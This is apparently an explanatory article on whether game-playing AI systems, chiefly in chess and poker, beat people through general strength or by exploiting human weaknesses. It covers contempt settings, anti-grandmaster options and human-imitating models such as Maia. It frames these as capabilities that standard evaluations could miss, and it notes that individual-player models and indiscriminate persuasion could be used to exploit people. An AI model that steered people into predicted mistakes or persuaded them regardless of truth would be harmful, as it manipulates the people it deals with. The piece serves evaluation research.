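# Do AI systems beat people by being better or by exploiting human weaknesses?

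## The difference between playing better and playing against people

Computer programs have beaten the best human players at checkers, chess, Go and several forms of poker. A program may win because it is stronger in general, meaning that it does well against capable opponents of any kind or on tasks with a correct answer. Or it may win because it has learned what people in particular get wrong. The difference matters for catastrophic risk because tests of general ability could miss a capability that works only on people.

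### Equilibrium and best response

Game theory distinguishes playing better from playing against people most clearly in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium strategy, which cannot lose on average to any opponent if neither seat has a built-in advantage or the players swap seats. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, point out that the programs that had by then surpassed people at checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all came from attempts to approximate an equilibrium, rather than to detect and exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

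In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to pick each option at random a third of the time. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, this strategy averages 0 against every opponent, so a player who uses it won't lose on average but can't take advantage of a weak opponent.

Against an opponent who plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, random play still earns an average of 0 per round. Always playing rock also averages 0, and always playing scissors loses an average of 0.25. Always playing paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, the strategy that earns the most against this opponent. But if the opponent notices and switches to always playing scissors, a player who keeps playing paper loses every round.

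*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) gives the formal measure of that danger, called exploitability. Let u(σ, τ) be the average payoff of strategy σ against strategy τ, and let v be the value of the game, the average payoff when both sides play an equilibrium. The exploitability of σ is the largest value of v − u(σ, τ) over all possible opponents τ. This is how much less than v the strategy earns on average against an opponent who plays the best response to it. Random play has an exploitability of 0, the rock-heavy opponent 0.25, and always-paper 1, the maximum.

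A player can also compromise by playing paper in a fraction p of rounds and choosing at random in the rest. This gains an average of 0.25p per round against the rock-heavy opponent but loses an average of p against one who has switched to scissors, four times as much. If those are the only two possibilities, the compromise gains on average only when the chance that the opponent still favours rock exceeds 80%.

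Playing against people therefore depends on the opponent model, the player's prediction of what the opponent will do, including mistakes. In the simplest kind, called fictitious play, the player counts how often the opponent has made each choice and plays the best response to those frequencies (McCracken and Bowling, 2004, *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*). This method eventually finds the best response to an opponent with fixed habits, but an opponent who knows the method can work out the player's next move in advance and beat it.

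Even rock-paper-scissors gives players a good deal to exploit. McCracken and Bowling report that the random player came 20th of 25 in a programming tournament, because most of the programs above it had beaten some weaker opponent. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) ran 1,000-round matches between 43 tournament programs. Random play averaged 0 per match, always-rock about −610, and the best program, Greenberg, about +288.

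Greenberg also lost fewer than 4 points per match, on average, to its worst opponent in the field. Evidently, a program that keeps changing its predictions can exploit others without being as exploitable as one that always plays paper. Greenberg's worst possible loss may be larger, since Lanctot and colleagues searched only the tournament programs for that opponent. When they trained new attackers against each program separately, the average loss they could inflict rose from 316 to 420.

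Poker shows more starkly that a best response to one opponent can be weak in general. Johanson and colleagues recorded the play of seven poker programs, modeled each from the frequencies of its actions, and computed a counter-strategy to each model. The counter-strategy to a weak program called A60 beat it by 2,170 thousandths of a small bet per hand, nearly three times what a player loses by folding every hand. A near-equilibrium program beat A60 by only 93. Yet the counter-strategy to A60 lost to the near-equilibrium program and to all six of the other programs, mostly by wide margins.

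### What a rating leaves out

The Elo rating, the usual summary of playing strength, would not reveal a specialist of this kind. Chess federations use it to give each player one number and predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. In the common version, which Regan sets out in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, a player rated d points higher should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, counting a draw as half. A lead of 100 points predicts about 64%, which agrees with the world chess federation's conversion table (FIDE, 2021), and a lead of 200 predicts about 76%.

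Rating differences add up. If A is rated 100 points above B, and B 100 above C, then A must be rated 200 above C, however well A's style works against C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) argues that real games often break this rule. Rock-paper-scissors breaks it completely. Three players who always play rock, paper and scissors respectively would beat one another in a circle and end up with equal ratings, which would predict an even match every time, although one side is certain to win. The paper also shows that a single number can put two players in the wrong order even without such a circle, if one narrowly loses to the other but does far better against a third.

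*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares the strategies in a game to a spinning top. Height represents strength that carries over from opponent to opponent, and width represents the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among strategies at the same height. A system that is especially good at beating people could be at an unremarkable height, and its rating would reflect little besides that height.

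### Three explanations of a win over a person

When a program beats a person, the obvious explanation is that the program is stronger overall, meaning that it finds better moves and would have beaten a machine as strong as that person just as easily.

Some risk-taking works against any weaker opponent, human or not. Regan notes that almost all chess players believe the game is a draw with best play from both sides. If so, many moves are equally good against a perfect opponent, and a program that treats them as equal may drift into a draw with an opponent it could have beaten. It does better to choose complicated positions, where the weaker side has more chances to go wrong. In *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, the grandmaster Sadler describes a setting that does this in the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero. The user enters that the opponent is, for example, 400 Elo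 points weaker, and the program plays more sharply to suit. The setting doesn't refer to people, so it should work about as well against a weak program.

Tactics that work on humans in particular depend on mistakes that people share, so that a system can learn them from some people and use them on others. Lanctot and colleagues tested a version of this on their rock-paper-scissors programs. They trained a neural network to predict the moves of 30 of them, and it was right 69% of the time in games among those 30. In games among the remaining programs, which were not used in training, it was right 56% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. So a population can share habits, at least when it consists of programs that people wrote for the same contest. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) describes training against an engine that emulates strong human play (see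 the section below).

A single game will rarely show which explanation is the right one, and all three can be at work in the same move.

### Human-specific advantage

Human-specific advantage is how much more success a system has against people than against non-human opponents of equal strength, and it isolates tactics against humans. Suppose a chess program scores 64% against other programs rated 2500 and 76% against people rated 2500, with both ratings on one reliable scale. The first result puts the program at about 2600 and the second at about 2700. Its human-specific advantage is 12 percentage points, or roughly 100 Elo points.

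Better moves would have raised the scores against both people and programs. Taking more risks would also have raised both, because the opposing programs were just as weak as the people. The gap between the two scores must therefore come from something about people.

Programs can also improve more against each other than against people. For years the Swedish Computer Chess Association rated chess programs almost entirely on games between programs. It anchored the ratings to 337 tournament games that programs had played against Swedish players between 1987 and 1991. By August 2000 the ratings had drifted so far too high, compared with results against people, that the association cut them all by 100 points. Sonas (2003), in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, argued that the drift had then resumed. On the Swedish list, the top programs of 2003 were rated about 200 points above those of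 three years earlier, but top programs' performance against humans had risen by only 62 points between 1998–2000 and 2001–2003.

Part of the reason, on his account, was that a program searching 17 moves deep has a large edge over one searching 15, but a human doesn't look nearly that far ahead and hardly notices the difference. Programmers could also play thousands of games against older commercial programs and find the holes in their opening libraries, which helped against those programs in particular. People, meanwhile, may have been learning how to play against machines, which would have widened the gap even if the machines hadn't changed.

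In Sonas's data, the programs did better and better as long one-on-one matches went on, but not in tournaments with many players. He attributed this mainly to human fatigue, though the humans may also have been using up their prepared openings. A program can beat a tired opponent without special tactics or an opponent model, but those wins would still count towards human-specific advantage. A positive figure therefore means that general strength and ordinary risk-taking can't fully explain the program's results, but it doesn't show which human weakness contributed.

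It is hard to establish that a human and a computer are of equal strength. Regan points out that games between computers do not connect to the human rating system, so a 2500 on one list may not mean the same as a 2500 on the other. He instead rates players by comparing each of their moves with a strong chess engine's evaluation, which puts humans and computers on one rough scale. For the 1997 match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, the method rates Deep Blue at 2850, plus or minus 190, and Kasparov at 2585, plus or minus 260, so the two ranges overlap. Regan acknowledges that the method measures accuracy more than the difficulty a player creates for the opponent. That may be good enough for matching opponents, but a test of the system itself could miss how it exploits human weaknesses, because a move that is slightly bad in theory but very hard for a human to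 face would lower the rating of whoever played it.

The size of the rating gap also matters. *Computers vs computers and humans* (Sonas, 2003) found that the strongest programs did worse than their ratings predicted against people more than 100 points below them, and better than predicted against players above 2600. When weak humans are compared with strong programs, this pattern alone could make a program seem to have a human-specific advantage, or hide a real one. The choice of non-human opponents matters too, since programs of equal strength can fail in different ways. A program trained to copy human moves would be a poor choice because it would also copy human mistakes. The discussion of statistical tests near the end covers how many games a fair comparison needs and how to analyze them.

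### Where people are partners or judges

In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibrium strategy is a fixed standard for judging play, and it exists whether or not humans play the game. How exploitable a system is can also be defined without reference to people.

Equilibrium is a weaker reference point when there are more than two players. Brown and Sandholm use the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far from the others as possible. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space players evenly. If each player computes one of them alone, the players will almost certainly not end up evenly spaced. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents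 a single learning method for several games, calls the equilibrium guarantee "less meaningful" outside two-player zero-sum games.

For six-player poker, Brown and Sandholm gave up on equilibrium as the goal and aimed for a program that consistently defeats human professionals. Their program, Pluribus, learned by playing copies of itself, without any human games, and it does not adapt to the habits of the players at the table. Measuring a program by its results against people is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it uses human-specific tactics.

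The distinction is even less clear in cooperative tasks. McCracken and Bowling observe that a worst-case strategy assumes the other player's goals are opposed to one's own, and that when this is false, the player can settle for far less than the game allows. Driving on the left is as good a rule as driving on the right, so someone who drives on the left where everyone else drives on the right is wrong only about what other people will do. In a task like that, predicting people is a large part of doing the task well, so it makes little sense to exclude it when measuring the system's "real" ability.

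When the task is to convince someone, success is measured by that person's response. There is no equilibrium strategy to use as a baseline, and it is far from obvious what a non-human listener of equal strength would be. Both a swindler and a doctor who explains a treatment in terms a frightened patient can follow draw on knowledge of people. Researchers can still check whether the claims are true and the argument is sound, then compare the results with how often listeners accept it. A system that persuades people equally well of true and false claims has an ability that a test of correct answers would not detect.

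## Rebel's anti-grandmaster option and the contempt setting

In 1998, when the best human players could still beat chess programs, the Dutch programmer Ed Schröder added an "anti-grandmaster" or "anti-GM" option to his commercial program, Rebel. He wrote it for a match with Viswanathan Anand, then the world's second-ranked player, and intended it to work specifically against people. By contrast, a contempt setting, like the one Sadler describes in Leela Chess Zero, is based only on the assumption that the opponent is weaker, so the program avoids safe, drawish play.

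### Rebel against Anand

Rebel had a good record against people before the anti-grandmaster option existed. The match announcement, Rebel (1998), lists results from the Aegon tournaments of 1991–1997, in which programs played humans. Rebel scored 25 points from 36 games, or 69.4%, the best of any program. Its rival Fritz scored 56.9%, also from 36 games. Schröder said in an interview (Aaron, *REBEL Not To Play Other Computers*) that the two programs were equal when they played each other, and credited Rebel's positional style for its better results against people. If so, Rebel had a larger human-specific advantage than Fritz. But luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five between two programs that were equally good against people.

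Schröder had also noticed that Rebel's results varied with the strength of its opponents. It beat players rated up to about 2200 almost every time. Players around 2400 often understood the position better than Rebel did but spoiled it with a mistake. Grandmasters took the initiative, making threats that Rebel had to answer, and from then on it often had no chance. The anti-GM option was supposed to prevent that.

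Schröder (1998) wrote in *Re*, a forum post from that March, of creating positions that are "unusual for the human brain". His ideas included open positions, one king less well protected than the other, aggressive play and an occasional weird pawn move. Open positions reward exact calculation, at which programs are stronger, and in unfamiliar positions a grandmaster can rely less on patterns from earlier games. He added that the difficult part was programming this without making the program play worse.

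The option also made the new version play differently from its predecessor, Rebel 9, which Anand could buy and prepare against. Schröder said after the match that the new version would sometimes pass over the moves that the normal Rebel considered best and choose ones that would "confuse the grandmaster" and keep the initiative. According to the manual for a later version, Schröder BV's *Anti-GM* (1999), the option makes Rebel treat the opponent as a grandmaster and take more risks.

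The match took place on the Italian island of Ischia on 21–23 July 1998, and Rebel won it 5–3. Its lead came entirely from the fast games. According to Rediff's *Speedy rebel blitzes Anand* (1998), Rebel won 3–1 in four games with five minutes per player and 1.5–0.5 in two games with fifteen minutes, one of which Anand lost on time. Anand took the two games at standard tournament speed 1.5–0.5, as Rediff's *Vishy pips Rebel in classic chess* (1998) reports. Rediff's *Rebel holds Anand to draw* (1998) describes Anand as the one who held on in the drawn game. In the game Anand won, Rebel overvalued a row of four connected pawns that he could easily stop. Schröder thought any computer would have lost that game.

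Eight games are too few to show whether the option helped. Rebel's four wins, two draws and two losses are compatible with a long-run score against Anand of about 34% to 91%, or with being anywhere from roughly 115 Elo points weaker than him to 400 points stronger. No games with the option switched off were available for comparison. Rebel had already done well in fast games without the option, beating the grandmaster Artur Yusupov 4–0 at blitz the year before. The manual says only that "we believe" Rebel would have scored less without the option.

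In Schröder's most informative test, his team played hundreds of games between the anti-GM version of Rebel and other chess programs before the match against Anand. They were willing to lose up to 5% of Rebel's score in return for better results against him. If that means five percentage points, it is about 35 Elo points between otherwise equal opponents. To their surprise, the option scored better than the normal settings, and they considered making it the default.

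So the option may simply have made Rebel better at chess, or at least better against the programs of 1998, because it fought for the initiative. In that case, a good result against Anand needs no special explanation. The option could still have helped more against people than against programs. Schröder guessed that it did, telling Aaron that Rebel 10 was 20–30 Elo points stronger than its predecessor against computers, and perhaps 50 or even 100 points stronger with the anti-GM style. The difference between those guesses would be an advantage specific to play against people, but he had no measurement of the second.

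### How contempt works

Suppose an engine can either force a draw, worth 0.50 points, or play a risky move that keeps the game going. The value of the risky move depends on the opponent, as in the invented numbers below. The expected score is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw.

| Choice | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force the draw | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
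| Risky move, equal opponent | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.45 |
| Risky move, weaker opponent | 45% | 30% | 25% | 0.60 |

An engine that assumes its opponent is equally strong takes the draw. With contempt, it uses the bottom row instead and plays on, which on average gains 0.10 points per game if the opponent is weaker and loses 0.05 if not. Playing on is therefore the better choice whenever the chance that the opponent is weaker exceeds one in three.

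A cruder way to get the same behaviour is to leave the estimates alone and count a draw as less than half a point. If a draw counts as 0.40, forcing one is worth 0.40, while the risky move against an equal opponent is worth 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.42. The engine then takes the risk against everyone, including opponents against whom it will lose points.

Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, had a contempt setting that discouraged it from simplifying the position when it was slightly behind. Nicolet (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180123-1326*, reports that a contempt of 40 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn's value) gained about 30 Elo points against an older Stockfish that was 130 points weaker. Against the then-current version, 20 was the highest value that passed a test to check that contempt did not weaken the engine. A value of 25 failed, and the developers chose 20 as the default. Every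 opponent in these tests was a program, so contempt can earn extra points without exploiting a human weakness.

### Leela's assumed rating gap

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) gained a more elaborate contempt setting in 2023. For each position, its neural network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The user can enter a rating for the players and a rating gap between them, and the program adjusts those three estimates before its search uses them.

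The adjustment first moves some of the probability of a draw to wins and losses, because lower-rated players make more mistakes and so draw fewer games. It then uses the rating gap to raise the stronger side's winning chances and lower the weaker side's. Lichess' *Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games* applies this to a single game. Setting both players to 2800 lowered the estimated chance of a draw, and making White 100 points weaker than Black then raised Black's winning chances.

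As in the invented example, the search will now pass up a safe draw for a complicated position. That November, the Lc0 project team put a bot on Lichess that uses the setting to play people in games it starts without one of its knights (Lc0, 2023). The team had suggested a rating of 2700 and a gap of 250 points for knight odds.

The setting makes the same adjustment for a person and an engine with the same rating, although they would probably make different mistakes. Suppose two positions have the same estimated chances, but in one the opponent's only good reply is a retreat that people tend to overlook. The setting can't favour that position, because a rating contains no information about which moves people overlook.

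Contempt also doesn't change the move predictions that Leela's network uses to suggest which moves are worth examining, so the developers recommend a search of at least 10,000 positions for the setting to have its intended effect. The search still includes replies that a weaker player would be unlikely to find. This kind of contempt models an opponent who does worse on average, but not how they do worse.

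### Handicap matches

By the 2000s programs were so strong that matches with grandmasters needed a handicap to be interesting. Handicap games also tested contempt in practice, because an engine that starts with fewer pieces depends on its opponent's mistakes.

In September 2008 the program Rybka lost an eight-game match 3.5–4.5 to Vadim Milov, who was rated 2705 and ranked 28th in the world. Larry Kaufman, who worked on Rybka and later on Komodo, describes the match in *The Milov vs. Rybka Handicap Match* (2008). Rybka won 1.5–0.5 over two games in which Milov's only advantage was the white pieces. It lost 0.5–1.5 when it played Black without a pawn, and 1.5–2.5 over four games in which it started without a rook and Milov without a knight.

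Rybka used a contempt setting of 50 throughout, and Kaufman wished he had set it higher in the handicap games. When Rybka was behind in material, it often closed the position by locking the pawns together because that made a draw more likely, but this was a poor choice against people. In one such game, Milov built up an attack while Rybka made delaying moves until it was too late. Kaufman thought that avoiding complicated tactics, as Milov did, was the proper strategy against a computer.

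He also suspected that games between engines exaggerate the differences in their strength by about 25%. Based on engine rating lists, Rybka's rating would be about 3200, but he thought 3100 was more realistic against top humans. This fits the drift Sonas found on the Swedish list, where programs gained more against each other than against people.

Seven years later, the developers of Komodo made a prediction from engine games, and a grandmaster promptly refuted it. Komodo had beaten an old version of Rybka 27–13 while starting two pawns down, and Jesse Gersenson, who organized Komodo's handicap matches, concluded that this was a bad sign for grandmasters rated 2500. In *13 years of computer chess*, Blass objected that by the same logic Komodo could beat every grandmaster at blitz while starting a knight down. He suspected that old programs play very badly when they are far ahead.

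Petr Neuman, a grandmaster rated 2464, played Komodo that August. Gersenson (2015), in *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs*, rates Komodo at 3300 and estimates that playing without two pawns lowers its strength by 400–700 Elo points. Even with the full 700 subtracted, the Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 69%. In the five games at two-pawn odds, it scored 20%, with two draws and three losses. Neuman kept his pawns solid, traded pieces and won the endgames. Komodo won a sixth game at a smaller handicap, and in September it beat the former top-ten player Sergei Movsesian 4.5–1.5, also at smaller handicaps.

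Five games is a small sample, but Kaufman gave a likely reason for Neuman's success in the forum discussion. He said that old programs would accept huge complications to improve their evaluation by a hundredth of a pawn, even when they were already winning. A grandmaster who is winning simplifies. The programs therefore gave Komodo chances that a person would not, and Komodo's human-specific advantage at two-pawn odds was probably negative.

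The Elo value of a handicap depends heavily on the opponent. Kaufman found that Komodo without a knight managed only three draws in 404 games against its previous version, which made the knight worth well over 1,000 Elo points. Earlier tests against unrelated engines had put its value at about 700. He thought the tests against related versions of Komodo were the better guide to games with people, because both sides evaluate the same positions as bad and the side with extra material avoids chaotic positions.

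The tester Kai Laskos used the same idea to measure contempt. He had Komodo give two pawns to a copy of itself that had a sixth of the thinking time, in matches of 500 games each. When the copy giving the pawns treated draws as normal while its opponent sought them, it performed 65 Elo points worse than its opponent. When it avoided draws, it performed 12 points better, a gain of 77 points. Laskos called the copy with less time "the human", but it was a weaker Komodo. Kaufman thought a very high contempt setting made Komodo too passive because it avoided exchanges.

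Komodo still lost 5–1 to the grandmaster Smerdon when it started without a knight. *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds* calls this the first formal match on record in which a grandmaster accepted knight odds in rapid chess, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon describes a final game in which interlocked pawns left Komodo no tactics to use. By Leela Chess Zero's count, Komodo's successor, Komodo Dragon, won three games, drew eight and lost ten in its three knight-odds matches with grandmasters, a score of 33%. Dragon did far better at smaller odds. In *GM Lenderman vs Dragon, two pawns and move Rapid*, Kaufman notes that it beat Hikaru Nakamura 6.5–1.5 at two-pawn odds, but that without a knight it performed like a player rated in the low 2400s.

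Some of the variation was unrelated to the human players. Picado (2021), in *Komodo Dragon vs GM Wirig knight odds match*, quotes Kaufman on a match that grandmaster Anthony Wirig won 6–3. Dragon scored 2.5 points in five games without its kingside knight but only 0.5 in four without its queenside knight. Kaufman attributed the difference to a standard opening in which White needs the queenside knight to chase away Black's queen.

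Dragon's developers also tested it against "simulated humans", but these turned out to be a doubtful guide. Dragon had an alternative search method, Monte Carlo tree search, which allows for the opponent choosing an inferior move. It did worse than the standard method against the simulated humans, but Kaufman said that it did better against real ones in rapid games. He came round to using it at faster speeds too after Dragon lost to the grandmaster Ben Finegold in January 2022, with one win, two draws and three losses. In *Komodo Dragon vs GM Ben Finegold knight odds match*, Smith (2022) suggested that real people differ from simulated ones mainly because their play varies more from game to game. Kaufman thought it mattered more that people examine far fewer moves. One six-game match is weak evidence for either view, but tuning a program against poor imitations of people could lead to the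 wrong settings. Leela's developers later had more success with networks trained against imitated humans.

### Do anti-human features only weaken an engine?

Programmers have disagreed about whether such features are worth having. In *Anti-Human feature*, a discussion on the forum TalkChess, MikeGL gave Rebel's option as an example. A programmer called lucasart proposed that an engine should use contempt and avoid exchanging pieces or letting pawns block each other, since a cautious human will try to close the position and move pieces back and forth until the game is drawn. He accepted that the engine would lose rating points against other engines as a result.

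Lyudmil Tsvetkov replied that a Stockfish with anti-human features would be an older, weaker Stockfish. He argued that the features wouldn't work against every human, because some players thrive on complications and a knowledgeable opponent would learn to exploit the engine's deliberate mistakes. He wanted programmers to fix the engine's positional weaknesses instead. Lucasart asked him for proof, and Tsvetkov offered none.

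The Stockfish tests partly support Tsvetkov's case, since contempt above 20 centipawns weakened the engine against an equal opponent. But the same tests showed a growing gain against a weaker one, so a lower engine rating doesn't imply worse results against people. Rebel's option apparently didn't weaken the program at all. Tsvetkov's point about adaptation is harder to dismiss, because Neuman drew his first two games and then found a plan that won three in a row. Neither side had the evidence that would settle the matter, which is a large set of games against people with a feature switched on and off, and a similar set against programs.

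Stockfish dropped its contempt option in June 2021 because the engine had moved from handwritten evaluation rules to a neural network, not because of any result against people. Nicolet (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058*, says that the developers tried hard to make contempt work with the network and "nothing really worked". They kept one component, which varies with the engine's evaluation of the current position, and renamed it "trend". Cardanobile (2018) had introduced it in *Dev Builds » 20180209-1807*. Removing the option did no measurable harm in more than 118,000 test games between versions of Stockfish. However, 93% of the 45,000 games played at the longer time limit were draws, which made any difference hard to detect in those games.

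Some users were glad that Stockfish dropped contempt. Birchfield (2021), in *Stockfish no longer has contempt*, pointed out that most people use the engine to analyze their own games, where contempt distorted the evaluation by 24 centipawns. Another user replied that contempt had always been meant to gain points against weaker engines, not to be accurate. A third said that the old setting rewarded keeping pieces on the board because Stockfish's advantage over a weaker opponent was greater with more pieces. He thought this approach was incompatible with the neural network, but a participant named Michel, in the same discussion, saw no reason why it should be.

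Leela's 2023 version shows that a neural network engine can use contempt, at least when the network estimates wins, draws and losses separately. Users can choose whether to apply it. In a top engine tournament, Leela played Stockfish with contempt set to zero.

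## Maia and other chess models that reproduce human mistakes

To set traps for people, a program would need not only a contempt setting but also a way to predict where they tend to go wrong. Since at least 2016, researchers have measured how predictable people's chess mistakes are, mostly in the hope of building better teaching programs and practice partners.

### Predicting when people blunder

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied positions with at most six pieces because computers have solved them all. They could therefore define a blunder exactly, as a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. The data covered 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 by strong tournament players.

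Their simplest measure of difficulty is β, the share of legal moves that are blunders. People behaved roughly as if they were c times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder, where c was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. The chance of a blunder is then β / (c − (c − 1)β). For the amateurs, this is about 6% when half the legal moves are blunders and 38% when 90% are. For the tournament players, it rises from about 1% to 8%.

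The difficulty of a position predicted blunders far better than the player's rating or the time left. On a set with equal numbers of blunders and sound moves, where guessing is right half the time, a model that used only difficulty was right 75% of the time. Ratings alone gave 55% and time left alone gave 53%, and adding either to difficulty did not improve the prediction. Skill mattered more when the model compared players who had faced exactly the same position, where ratings alone gave 62% and ratings and time together gave 63%.

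A system could therefore make its opponents err more often by steering them into positions where most moves are wrong. Players rated 2700 blundered more often in positions where 90% of the moves were blunders than amateurs rated 1200 did in positions where 30% were. But this should work on any opponent who sometimes moves carelessly, including a weak program, so it is closer to ordinary risk-taking than to a tactic against humans. Anderson and colleagues also found a few common positions in which stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones. These positions are more likely to involve a human weakness, because something people learn as they improve may be misleading them.

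In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) extended the question to complete games, where no table of correct answers exists. They counted a move as a blunder if, by Stockfish's evaluations, it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. On another balanced test set, a neural network given only the board position predicted whether the player would blunder with 67.7% accuracy. Adding the players' ratings, the clock and Stockfish's evaluation of the position raised this to 71.7%.

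Blunders were easier to predict for groups than for individuals. For positions that had occurred more than ten times, the best network correctly predicted whether more than a tenth of the players had blundered 76.9% of the time. Group predictions like these could be enough for a system that plays thousands of people.

### How Maia works

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia to predict which move a person would make, rather than only whether the person would make a mistake. Maia is a human-imitating model, a network trained on records of human play. Its design comes from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela Chess Zero recreates AlphaZero, and both use a network to guide a search.

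McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg replaced the self-play games with human games from the website Lichess. They kept only games in which both players' ratings fell in the same 100-point band, and trained one network for each of the nine bands from 1100 to 1900, using 12 million games per network. Each network receives the position and the last six moves by each side, and learns to give a high probability to the move the person played next, whether good or bad.

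Maia predicts the move to which its network assigns the highest probability, without searching ahead. Adding even a small search made its predictions 5–10 percentage points less accurate, and including the recent moves in the network's input made them about 3 points more accurate.

The usual test is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's first choice is the move the person played. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out the first five moves by each side, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Maia's networks reached 51–53%, and each was most accurate for players rated close to those whose games it had learned from. The best version of Leela reached 46%, and the versions of Stockfish reached 33–41%.

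Engines do worse at matching human moves because they search for the best move, so they match a person only when the person finds it too. Weaker engines generally matched even fewer moves. Stockfish matched up to 41% when it searched 15 half-moves deep and only 35% when it searched five. The strongest version of Leela matched 46% and the weakest 26%. A weakened engine still searches for the best move, but it misses it in different ways than a person does. A shallow engine and a club player can therefore be equally strong while making quite different mistakes, and a test of whether an AI has an advantage specifically against humans needs such a pair of opponents.

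All the models predicted good moves more accurately than bad ones, since there are many ways to go wrong. Maia was still better than Leela at predicting blunders. Maia matches only about half of all moves, but it can still help set traps because it gives a probability for every legal move. Suppose a trap lowers a player's winning chances by 2 percentage points if the opponent avoids it and raises them by 20 if the opponent falls for it. Setting the trap raises the player's winning chances on average whenever the probability that it works is above one in eleven, so the mistake doesn't have to be the opponent's most likely move.

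### Maia-2, Allie and Maia-3

The nine Maia networks were trained separately, so they could predict that players at one level would find the right move, players at the next level would miss it, and players above that would find it again. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced them in *Maia-2* with one network that receives both players' ratings. In their own test, it matched 53.3% of players' moves, against 51.4% for the best single Maia network. Consistency improved more, with the predicted chance of the correct move rising steadily with rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original networks. Tang and colleagues note that perfect accuracy is out of reach, because even the same person won't always choose the same move in the same position.

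*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduces Allie, which works like a language model, with chess moves in place of words. It learned from 91 million human games and takes the whole game so far as input. It also predicts how long a person will think, with a correlation of 0.70 between predicted and real times, and when they will resign. It resigned in 86% of the positions where the human player had resigned, and in only 0.1% of the others.

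Maia-3 is the most accurate of these general models. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the 884,049 positions from fast games that Zhang and colleagues had used for Allie. GPT-3.5, which appears in the table below, is a general language model that OpenAI did not build for chess.

| Model | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
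| Allie | 55.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Maia (network closest to the player's rating) | 51.6% |

Maia-2 was trained on slower games than those in this test, which may have lowered its performance. Six years of work added 5.5 percentage points overall.

Monroe and colleagues also used the same network design to play strong chess rather than predict human moves. They trained a version on games that Leela had played against itself, and it made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger than an older type of network did. Leela later beat Stockfish in several tournaments with networks of this design. Whether the design predicts human moves or plays strong chess therefore depends on the training data and the target.

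Search made Maia worse at predicting club players' moves, but it helps predict the moves of the strongest players. Allie predicted moves better with search for players rated about 2300 and above. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) had Stockfish evaluate Maia-3's 16 most likely moves and trained a small network to adjust their probabilities. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1% for fast games by Lichess players rated above 3000, with almost no gain below 2800. This is probably because elite players calculate well enough to reject a natural-looking move that fails.

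### Models of one person

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained Maia further on the games of one player at a time, for 400 players. This raised its accuracy at predicting the player's moves by 4–5 percentage points on average, nearly as much as the improvement from Maia to Maia-3. But the gain depended on having many games by the player. Accuracy rose from 52.8% to 58.0% with 40,000 games and from 53.2% to 55.0% with 5,000, but fell from 52.7% to 49.7% with 1,000.

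The models could also identify individual players. Given 100 games by an unknown member of the group, they named the right player 98.3% of the time. Openings explain part of this, since accuracy fell to 55% without the first 15 moves by each side. But when McIlroy-Young and colleagues used only the blunders, accuracy was 98.9%, so people's mistakes identify them at least as well as their good moves do.

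Later methods need much less data. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) builds individual models on top of Maia-2, and Carlson reports that about 20 games are enough to do this. Individual modeling helps less with very strong players. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) found that individual training raised average accuracy by only 0.5% over Maia-2. In Carlson's tests on players rated above 3000, adding a description of the player's style gained 0.2 percentage points.

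Accuracy may understate what such models capture. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) modeled eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen, without using any games they had played against each other. Hanna then had the models play one another and compared the results with 1,609 real games. There were 40,320 possible ways to match the models to the players, and with one of the two main methods, the correct matching gave the best fit between the models' openings and those in the real games. However, the set-up also steered all the models away from moves that Stockfish rated poor, so the result is better evidence about openings than about mistakes.

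### Opposite uses of the same predictions

McIlroy-Young and colleagues developed Maia to help people. They contrast their work with earlier opponent modeling, which tried to exploit weaknesses, and say they want to make a strong program better at teaching people. They suggest training players on mistakes that a model of the individual player predicts but the general model doesn't, since other players at that level avoid them. A rival could use the same predictions to decide which positions to aim for. The researchers themselves warn that someone could practise against a model of a particular person to beat that person.

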